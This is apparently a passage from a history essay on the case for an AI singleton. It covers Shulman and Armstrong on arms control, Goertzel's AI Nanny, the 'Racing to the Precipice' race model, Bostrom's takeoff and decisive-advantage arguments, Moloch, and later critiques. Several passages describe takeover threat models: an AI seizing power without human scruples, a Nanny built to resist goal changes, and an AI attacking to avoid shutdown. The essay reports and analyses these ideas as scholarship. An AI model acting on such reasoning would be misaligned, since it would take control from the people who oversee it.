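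Shulman also suggested a way for rival states to use copies to trust each other. If two states were each governed by copies from their own superorganism, they could send teams with members from both to inspect everyone for treaty violations. Open-source software would protect the inspectors from tampering, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent codes. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to their saved versions so that they couldn't take military secrets home. If more states joined, the system could grow into a global singleton without conquest.

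Shulman concluded that emulations would make a singleton with bad values more likely and uncontrolled competition less likely. He recommended careful selection and testing so that the first emulations would be benevolent, but he left open who should select them. The people who selected them would have enormous influence, as would anyone who controlled the saved files. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he extended the argument to other intelligent programs. Companies now run huge numbers of copies of a single AI model, so his reasoning about copies no longer depends on brain scanning.

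Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*. He pointed out that organisms and human organisations enforce shared values on a small scale, as in a team or firm, but much less on a large one. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single version would therefore lose a lot of innovation. He thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more efficiently. For example, before starting its life, an emulation might agree to end it when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expected emulation organisations to be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to cover the world.

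These are good reasons to doubt that market competition alone would lead to a singleton. They apply less to a government that deliberately uses copies as guards, since guards don't need to innovate much. If Caplan was right that a world state could survive stagnation, the loss of innovation would hardly matter once the state had no rivals.

### Harder to control than nuclear weapons

Shulman's joint inspectors could help only after emulations existed, but since 2009 he had also been asking how states might restrain each other before then. In the abstract of his paper on arms control, he noted that people who expected attempts to slow AI would fail sometimes pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He wanted to examine how far the two cases differed. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that controlling AI would benefit states more than controlling nuclear weapons, but would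 be harder.

One difference from the nuclear race is how much the leader could gain. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not use its four-year lead over the Soviet Union to secure a permanent monopoly. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of a few months might be enough in an intelligence explosion, because it could put the leading state many generations of technology ahead. That state might then be able to disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons.

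AI might also cause a catastrophe while its makers were still developing it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Their decision to go ahead is therefore little evidence of what leaders would do if the danger were large. An AI accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of winning would go mainly to the winner. Shulman and Armstrong warned that the states most optimistic or careless about the risk would be more likely to take the lead. If five governments estimate the chance of a disaster at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, and the true figure is 20%, the one that estimates 5% will probably move fastest.

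A treaty could prevent this, but it would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong thought inspectors would have to monitor both people and computers throughout every participating country. The enormous data centres behind today's leading models make part of that job easier than it looked in 2011. Punishment might still fail, because a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion could become too strong for anyone to punish.

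Shulman and Armstrong also saw a possible way out. An early AI might give some states a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, and those states could then impose safety rules on everyone else and develop the next systems slowly. They recognised that a country with such a monopoly might make its position permanent, and cited Caplan on totalitarianism, as Shulman had in 2010.

### A guardian for two hundred years

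In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine guardian whose power would expire. It would prevent disasters while people worked out how to create a superintelligence safely. He developed the idea in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012).

Goertzel argued that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people would become less able to watch for it. He considered permanent restrictions undesirable. He thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, which would have to keep its goals while making itself vastly more intelligent, something nobody knew how to achieve.

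The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems throughout the world, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to factories, cars and buildings. Its built-in goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods, and preventing any technology that would stop it from doing its job. It would resist changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

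The time limit is meant to deal with permanence, the feature of a bad singleton that worried Bostrom and Caplan most. But if nobody had found a safe successor by then, Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. The 2012 article even considers a version that would prevent superintelligence forever. The rule for handing over power also requires only that the successor be more intelligent. Goertzel clearly hoped it would be good too, but a machine that follows its instructions exactly might hand power to a successor that wasn't.

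Goertzel answered a long list of complaints, including that the plan would require a world government. He agreed that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they did. He expected cooperation to become easier as leaders came to understand the dangers of new technology.

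Others feared that the developers would secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel replied that people who suspected this might capture and torture the developers to get the password, which would give the developers a reason not to try it. This threat could deter them only until they switched the machine on, because an obedient Nanny could then protect them. Goertzel also favoured an open, international and democratic project, which is therefore the more serious safeguard, though it would require the international trust that the plan was partly meant to replace.

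Goertzel wrote only "Oops" when asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch. He conceded that even if the Nanny were instructed to consider that it might be misunderstanding its instructions, it might misunderstand that instruction too. He accepted that the idea was odious, but said the same of government, which he still thought necessary. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that people who feared power would corrupt the machine were mistaken about which minds can be corrupted.

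The plan depends on designers being able to write down the system's goals explicitly. Goertzel expected this to be possible with advanced AI, but admitted that the job would be harder if the machine were modelled on the brain and its makers did not understand it well. Today's leading models are closer to the harder case, because developers train them on data and can only partly tell what goals the models have learned. One reader raised the more immediate problem that other groups might be building their own general AIs at the same time, some of them warlike, so the Nanny's developers would have to win a race first.

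### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race. In their model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. If µ is 10, capabilities usually differ so much that dropping every precaution seldom changes the winner, but if µ is 0.1, cutting safety affects the result much more than capability does.

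The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They began with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, which they thought was close to the real situation at the time. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with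 probability 1/n and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(en), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

This holds when µ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance is 80%. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it is also less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

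If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins. When µ is less than en − e + 1, the chance of a disaster is

1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

In the example, a team's safety level is its capability divided by the number of teams. With two teams, the better one has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of a disaster is 67%. With five teams, the best one has an average capability of 5/6, so its average safety is 1/6 and the chance of a disaster is 83%.

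When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again capped at 1. For example, if Δ is 0.2 and e is 1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a second team with a level just under 0.3. The second team would take that risk, because it prefers a 30% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at nothing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.2, where the second team would have to give up all precautions to catch up. As long as µ is no greater than e, the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ equals e, this again comes to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. For larger µ the formula has an extra term, because some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe.

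The table shows the chance of a disaster at µ = 1, with full enmity and with half as much.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity, e, always reduces the danger in this model. Hanson had warned in 2008 that talk of an all-out race could bring one about, and in the model such talk would do harm by raising e. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of a disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

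Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when none of them knows what any team can do. In the example at full enmity, even the most capable team possible is no more careful when it knows its strength than when it knows nothing. This seems to count against inspections, which would reveal what each side could do, but they noted that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. Trust can matter more. Two hostile teams that know nothing have a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If inspections revealed everything but halved the enmity, the chance would fall to 42%.

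Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries, and directing research towards methods that offer little reward for cutting corners. They also suggested that teams merge, an idea people were still debating in the 2020s.

### A winner whose AI works

The model leaves out a lot. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and each settles on its safety level at once instead of adjusting it as the race goes on. All of them know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, so no team is overconfident in the way Shulman and Armstrong had warned about. No government steps in, either. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay from the same circle of writers, predicts that the American military would at some point confiscate a private project. In that case the people who built the AI might not decide how to use it.

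Most importantly, the model omits any harm done by a winner whose AI works as intended, and counts that outcome as a success. Any dislike a rival has for the result appears only in e, as a reason to hurry, and people outside the race do not appear at all. In the model, a team builds its own AI less carefully the more it fears that its rival would become a tyrant.

Including the missing harm requires another probability, t, the chance that a successful winner uses its AI to impose a permanent tyranny. The total chance of a terrible outcome is then (1 − s) + st. For the two ignorant teams at full enmity, using Caplan's 25% for t as an illustration, the total is 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%. With five teams it is 85%. If all the teams merged, the new project would have no rival and no reason to cut safety, so only the 25% would remain. Merging looks much better on these numbers, but it would be worse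 than a race between two teams if the merged project had more than a 62.5% chance of becoming a tyranny. The model does not determine whether a merger would raise or lower t. A project with members from many countries might be harder for one faction to capture, but if a faction did capture it, nobody outside would be strong enough to resist.

Readers of LessWrong had discussed the outsiders' position four years earlier. PhilGoetz (2009), in *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?*, guessed that American voters of both parties would want a singleton to look after them, either as a stern father or as an indulgent mother. Readers voted the post down, but the discussion in the comments was more serious. Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on the race model, wrote that he wanted a singleton because the alternatives seemed worse. The commenter wedrifid expected other countries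 to use nuclear weapons against an American project. Even if they didn't, he thought one of the American armed services would probably try to seize it before it was finished.

Another reader, DanArmak, argued that letting someone else build a singleton meant giving up one's independence completely and forever, so any powerful group would try to prevent it and anyone building one would work in secret. Vladimir Nesov replied that a singleton friendly to all of humanity would still be better than an existential risk, even if somebody else built it. DanArmak agreed, but asked how an outsider could know that the machine would be friendly to everyone and not just its makers, or that the makers had made no fatal mistake.

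DanArmak imagined a foreign government or a start-up that says it is building a singleton for the good of mankind. It refuses to let anyone inspect its work, for fear of competition, and turns down offers of help. Outsiders could bomb the project, or capture its technology and use it themselves, perhaps in an open effort that anyone could join. They could also ignore the project, defend it or start a rival one. He predicted that most governments would bomb it or try to capture it. Good intentions would not protect the builders, because builders with bad intentions would make the same promises. He thought a project open enough to satisfy most people would have to be so open that effectively no separate groups remained.

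## 2014: How Superintelligence gets from a lead to a singleton

In the race model, the first team to build a powerful AI won, and most of the LessWrong readers assumed the same. Bostrom argued for this at length in *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a machine with roughly human abilities might improve very quickly and put one project far ahead of the others. A big enough lead would give that project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate the world. The project, or the machine itself, would then probably use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom hedged every step, and wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

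### The speed of the takeoff

Bostrom used "takeoff" for the climb from human-level intelligence to a level far above that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, giving governments time to negotiate treaties and try out new institutions. A moderate one would last months or years. A fast one would last minutes, hours or days, and people could do little except carry out plans they had already made. Bostrom acknowledged that no change of this size had ever happened so quickly, but he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

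He started from a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once a machine reached human level. Its owners could buy more computers and run more copies of it. If programmers lacked one key insight, finding it might let them jump from a machine well below human level to one well above it. Or a machine might understand text only as well as a ten-year-old, but read so fast that it mastered the Library of Congress within weeks.

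Optimization power would probably grow at the same time. Success would attract money and researchers, and the machine would begin to help with its own improvement. "Crossover" was Bostrom's term for the point at which the machine contributes more to that improvement than everyone else put together.

Suppose that people working at a steady pace double a system's capability every 18 months, and that the system adds effort of its own in proportion to its capability. Start the clock when its contribution equals theirs. Bostrom's equations imply that the time it then needs to become m times as capable is

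t = 18 × log₂(2m/(m + 1)) months.

The first doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and a thousandfold improvement takes just under 18 months. The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, so its assumptions must fail before then. In Bostrom's example, which he meant only as an illustration, ordinary progress turns into an explosion without any new discovery at the crossover.

### From a head start to a decisive advantage

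If a takeoff lasts a few days, the leading project will almost certainly finish before another one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. To see how large a head start is normal, Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union first reached six military and space milestones. The gaps ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to about 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are all longer than a takeoff of a few days and shorter than one that lasts decades.

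In a moderate takeoff, the leading project might or might not gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its closest rival starts the same process six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival does not reach the crossover until month 15. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader has three months to disable its rival before the rival's growth becomes explosive.

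Rivals can often narrow a gap by copying the leader. Bostrom compared them to cyclists who ride in the shelter of the rider in front. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a project far behind might be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it could steal them. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

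The people who build the first superintelligence might not be the ones who control it. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, but the American government decided what to do with the bomb. If a government saw a takeoff coming, Bostrom expected it to nationalise projects at home and perhaps steal or destroy projects abroad. He also thought intelligence agencies might miss the signs, or political leaders might ignore their warnings.

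### The American nuclear monopoly

A project with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. Bostrom's closest historical comparison was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. He thought the United States might have had a decisive military advantage, or could have built one, and he described two ways it could have tried to create a singleton.

The violent way was to build a large arsenal, threaten to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme, and carry out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The peaceful way was to trade the nuclear monopoly for a strong international authority.

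The United States tried a version of the peaceful way in 1946 with the Baruch Plan. An agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. An expensive and very dangerous arms race followed.

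In terms of the example of the two arming states, the plan offered the Soviet Union an enforcer, but Stalin had no reason to believe it would be neutral. In *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 discussion by an online group reading the book, one commenter pointed out that the Soviets refused before they had a bomb. Being behind did not make them willing to accept a permanent minority position. Bostrom told a similar story about 1986, when Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

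The comparison with AI is loose, as Bostrom said. Some readers doubted that a few atomic bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union, which had just survived losing much of its territory and army. The United States did not conquer its rivals or persuade them to form a world authority. The closest historical case to a decisive lead produced no singleton, so Bostrom had to explain why AI might be different.

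### Why an AI might act where a government held back

Bostrom listed several things that restrain people but might not restrain a machine. One is that people usually value extra resources less the more they already have. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of getting ten times as much. The gamble breaks even on average, but losing would ruin the state and winning would not make it ten times better off. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might value the tenth planet as much as the first, and it would then take the gamble if the odds rose to 11%.

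People also refuse to do some things whatever the reward, and they often settle for something good enough. They hesitate to seize power because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might have no such scruples, and it might predict the results of seizing power much better.

Human plotters also have reason to fear each other. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the remaining 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI with one set of goals would have no accomplices to worry about.

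Finally, conquest with nuclear weapons would have done almost unthinkable harm. A country with a much larger technological lead might disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or use brilliant propaganda to persuade their people to accept global unity. If it did this to set up a fair and representative world government, Bostrom wasn't sure there would be any "cogent moral objection". But one could reasonably object that nobody had asked the rest of the world beforehand, and that propaganda too powerful to resist is not a fair way to get consent.

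The argument about cost applies equally to a government with a superintelligence and to a superintelligence acting alone. The other arguments assume a unified agent that pursues its goals without limit. Today's leading models learn from human writing and may pick up some human scruples, though researchers cannot yet reliably tell how well these would hold under pressure. Companies also run many copies of the same model on different tasks, and the copies may not always act as one agent.

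### A threshold that humanity has already passed

Bostrom also asked how capable a singleton would have to be to secure a great future. He imagined one that was patient, understood existential risks and had no intelligent opponents. Such a singleton exceeds what he called the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if its abilities would let it eventually colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bad luck might wipe out a civilisation below the threshold, but one above it would almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reached an extremely high level.

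Bostrom thought the threshold was very low. A superintelligence might need only a screen to instruct one human accomplice. A wise singleton with today's technology and ordinary human minds would also pass. It could begin by improving education and collective decision-making, and put off synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had studied them thoroughly. It would have time to wait because natural disasters that could end humanity are rare. Bostrom suggested that humans might have passed the threshold soon after the species evolved, and that they were perhaps already past it 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, although a singleton was not realistic then.

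According to *Superintelligence*, present-day humanity falls short of this future "merely" because it is neither a singleton nor wise. This may be the book's strongest argument for a singleton, because it implies that people already have enough intelligence and technology and lack only coordination and patience. But the definition assumes wisdom and the absence of opponents, which may be the two hardest conditions to meet. Unifying the world would not by itself make its rulers wise, and an unwise singleton with the same technology could destroy itself.

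### Life among many machine powers

If no project gets a decisive advantage, the result is multipolar. Bostrom explored this case with a model he associated mainly with Hanson, in which digital minds are cheap, governments regulate little and the law protects property well.

Bostrom compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors took over their work. If machines could do nearly every job for less than it costs to feed a person, wages would fall below what people need to survive. People could still find work where customers insisted on a human, such as an athlete or artist, but nobody knows how common that preference would be.

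Unlike horses, people own capital, which earns about 30% of the world's income, with the rest going to workers. In Bostrom's model the owners' share would approach 100% of a vastly larger total, so even modest savings could become a fortune. He thought a single country might be able to give everyone on Earth a generous income by spending no larger a share of its income than many countries currently spend on foreign aid.

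Population growth could undo this, as Bostrom had warned in 2004, because digital minds could copy themselves until they used up all the available hardware. A family or state that limited its numbers and saved its money might stay rich, while others had children or copied themselves until they had only enough to survive. If machines invested better than humans, the human share of wealth would shrink towards zero, although the amount could keep growing as long as the machines respected human property. Bostrom imagined poor descendants stunting their growth to save on food, or surviving as minimally conscious brains in vats.

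Most of the minds in such a world might be machine workers. Bostrom thought it would hardly matter whether they were slaves or free, because a free worker on subsistence wages would also get only the bare necessities. Investors could copy the most compliant workers and delete the copies when they grew tired, much as Shulman had suggested. Bostrom did not know whether these workers would be happy, because the most productive state of mind might be either joyful eagerness or a sullen fear of making mistakes. He also repeated a point from his 2004 paper, that in the longer run competition might favour minds with no consciousness at all.

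All this describes a world with few rules. Several powers could each choose to limit copying and protect their workers, but Bostrom doubts that they would, because a power that did so might fall behind the others.

### From many powers back to one

Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not last. Suppose two projects complete the takeoff three days apart, too close together for either to dominate. If their machines do research a million times faster than people, three days equals more than 8,000 years of human research. The leader might use that time to make a second breakthrough, such as a much better kind of AI, and then take over. This would fail if its discoveries leaked as fast as it made them. Digital rulers would also have less to fear from retaliation, for the reason Shulman had given in 2010.

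The powers might instead unite by treaty. They could gain a lot by avoiding wars, settling space at a sensible pace and limiting population growth, but each would worry that the others might cheat. Lie detectors would help, although a leader could order subordinates to break the treaty in secret and then erase her memory of giving the order. Deterring violations might take an agency strong enough to defeat any signatory. Bostrom recognised that such an agency would itself be a singleton, and called it "a global superintelligent Leviathan". He thought the parties might trust it if they designed it together and knew how to give a machine reliable goals.

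They would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. A machine might be able to bind itself irrevocably and prove that it had done so. It could then announce that it would reject any deal that gave it less than 99% of the benefit, which would leave the others a choice between 1% and nothing. The others could protect themselves by committing first to refuse unfair offers, so whoever moved first would have an enormous advantage. If two parties made incompatible commitments, they might fail to reach an agreement, or even go to war.

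Bostrom saw no clear reason why the parties would take long to reach an agreement if they were going to reach one at all. If they failed, one side might win a war and form a singleton, or the conflict might never end. Most of the paths he described therefore lead to a singleton, even when the takeoff produces no single winner.

### How far Bostrom favoured a singleton

Bostrom called the prospect of one superintelligence taking control "menacing", but also thought it "very doubtful" that a multipolar outcome was desirable. He expected some singleton to form and thought a good one better than uncontrolled competition, but he did not tell any project to try to create one. He thought the outcome would depend on the singleton's values, which would depend on whether its makers knew how to control their machine and what they wanted from it.

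Bostrom's recommendations were mostly about cooperation. Rivals who worked together would have less reason to neglect safety, as the race model had also suggested, less reason to attack each other, and would be more likely to share the benefits. He argued that sharing should appeal even to selfish people, because the universe seems to contain more than one galaxy for every person alive, and most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

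Bostrom thought cooperation should start early, while nobody knew who would win. But he worried that a formal worldwide project might speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so for the time being he proposed only a moral norm, the "common good principle", that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. He also accepted that a group of nations might build a superintelligence together and refuse to let the project become a world authority. In the last chapter he asked mainly for more research on strategy and for a community of capable people and donors. He wrote that for many important factors, nobody knew which direction of change would be good.

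One passage makes a singleton sound gentler than Bostrom's definition allows. He wrote that if a single project won without any earlier cooperation, the result would still be "an extreme degree of collaboration", because a singleton is by definition a highly collaborative social order. It would be collaborative only in the sense that nobody would be left to compete with it, so a dictatorship that had disarmed everyone else would also qualify.

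Some readers thought Bostrom recommended more forceful measures than he did. In a 2015 review essay, Goertzel took him to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. Bostrom did discuss governments taking over or outlawing civilian projects, but he was mostly predicting what they would do if they saw the danger.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

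Many people met the case for a singleton in a blog post rather than in *Superintelligence*. Alexander (2014) made it in *Meditations on Moloch*, published on the blog *Slate Star Codex* on 30 July. He used the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves nobody better off. He called such situations "multipolar traps".

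One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, and the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

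Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, politics and the economy. He thought people had escaped the worst of it so far partly because competition had not yet had the time or the technology to strip everything else away. A central ruler could end the traps, but the ruler might be a Stalin, and more ruthless foreign competitors might defeat even a good one. He concluded that humanity's best hope was what he called a Gardener, which would stand above all the competitors and shape the world according to human values. He hoped a superintelligence could do this. The worry is Bostrom's, but Alexander turned a possibility Bostrom had weighed into something to hope and work for.

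Critics pointed out that competition has governed life on Earth for about four billion years without destroying everything of value. A defender can reply that living things survived competition partly by changing what they valued, whereas Alexander wanted present human values to survive. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed over the same issue in 2008.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Perfect Competition*, accepted that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one on which people compete. But he argued that real competition must be imperfect, because value still exists, and he thought imperfect competition was good and necessary. This fairly describes the past, but instant copying and perfectly loyal workers in Bostrom's digital economy would remove some of the imperfections, which is a reason to worry about the future.

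Others thought Alexander had assumed that people are completely selfish, and that a little kindness would be enough to escape the traps. His fish farm example allows a rough test of this. A farmer's filter saves him $1 a month and saves the other 999 farmers $1 each. If he cares about their money 5% as much as his own, the filter is worth about $51 a month to him, far less than the $300 it costs. Kindness could solve this trap, but he would have to care about their money roughly 30% as much as his own.

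The county could also fine farmers who switch off their filters. An authority needs power only over the people caught in the trap, so a local government is enough for the lake. Only traps that involve the whole world, such as an arms race between great powers, support the case for a Gardener for the whole world.

### Whether growth can keep accelerating

The argument for a decisive advantage depends heavily on a fast or moderate takeoff. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this would require rapid growth to continue while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude, and that defenders of the idea had not given strong enough evidence for this. Rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off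 at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each researcher's contribution fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed far more labour and money to keep up the pace.

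How much this matters depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Suppose an AI does all the research on its own improvement, and its research effort is proportional to its capability. It starts improving at a rate that, if held constant, would double its capability in a year. The table shows how long it takes to become a thousand times more capable.

| Effort needed for each further doubling | Time to improve a thousandfold |
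|---|---|
| Stays the same, as in Bostrom's example | 12 months |
| Rises by 14% each time | 15 months |
| Doubles each time | 6.9 years |
| Quadruples each time | 999 years |

The 14% comes from the figures for chips, where an eighteen-fold rise over about 21 doublings is roughly 14% per doubling. On these assumptions, the fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites for chips would hardly slow an explosion, because an AI could supply the extra researchers itself. Drug research looks much less favourable. The assumptions are also generous to Bostrom, because a thousand times as many researchers may not get a thousand times as much done if they have to wait for experiments, factories or electricity.

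Evidence from AI now supports part of Bostrom's premise by showing that machines can speed up their own development. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, and progress had become faster. But people still direct much of this work, so the crossover appears to lie ahead. If a takeoff has begun, it has so far been closer to Bostrom's moderate kind than to his fast one, and several companies are going through it together. His analysis leaves open whether one of them could pull far ahead, because a small lead before the crossover could become a large one after it.

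One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump has weakened. He imagined a machine that reached human level and only then read through the world's libraries, but developers train today's models on enormous amounts of text from the beginning. The leading models also need very expensive data centres, which are harder to multiply quickly than a program on a single computer. Bostrom had mentioned this difficulty as one reason a slow takeoff remained possible.

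Even if an AI's intelligence grew very rapidly, its power might not grow to match. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noted that brain size had increased much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Human power also comes from language, writing and accumulated knowledge, but an AI can use all of these too, so Davis's point is a better reason to be unsure how much power an AI would gain than to be confident that it would gain little.

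### Danger without dominance

An AI might do enormous harm without being able to rule the world. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher on AI risk, argued in 2018 that Bostrom's threshold of a decisive strategic advantage was too high. An AI would be dangerous if it had a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a catastrophe for human society, and several AIs could have one at the same time. An AI might attack with only a modest chance of success if it expected people to shut it down otherwise. On this view, good evidence that no project will gain a decisive advantage is a reason to worry less about permanent world domination, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

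This gives people who fear a singleton a harder problem, since they need some way to stop many dangerous actors without putting one in charge. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed a decentralised answer. They argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, which combines human and machine minds, knows far more than any individual and keeps getting smarter. It has no single goal, but because much of its activity comes from voluntary dealings between people, it tends, imperfectly, to move towards things people want. They thought it better to strengthen this process than to replace it with a machine that pursues goals somebody has written down.

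Peterson and colleagues suggested detecting weapons too small for inspectors to see with a network of automatic monitors that would watch the world and each other. The monitors would reveal nothing to any human unless they detected something that everyone had agreed in advance to treat as an alarm. Anyone could inspect the design, and all the participating countries would switch the network on at the same moment. The open design and simultaneous start answer two complaints outsiders might have about a singleton, that its builders work in secret and that one side gets it first.

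The plan requires software that attackers cannot break into. Peterson and colleagues wrote that computer scientists had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that the world had built trillions of dollars' worth of systems on insecure foundations and was reluctant to replace them. They feared that even a disastrous attack would only lead people to spend more on familiar methods that do not work.

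The finished network would also hold "an effective monopoly of force", and would take immediate physical action against any monitor that malfunctioned. By Bostrom's broad definition it might count as a singleton, though one with no ruler and few prohibitions. Its designers wanted no centre that somebody could capture, but somebody would still have to write the list of alarms and decide how to change it. If the network worked as intended, nobody could resist it by force.

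## 2015–2026: The single winner as a reason to race

Bostrom predicted that one project might come to dominate the world, but he did not tell any project to try. Still, people who accepted the prediction had a reason to race, because it matters a great deal who wins, and most people trust themselves and their allies more than their rivals. The founders of OpenAI reasoned this way in 2015, and by 2024 others were applying the same argument to the United States. Critics replied that a race would probably not produce the safe victory its supporters expected.

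### "Someone other than Google"

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from emails that became public after Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, lists them in order. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

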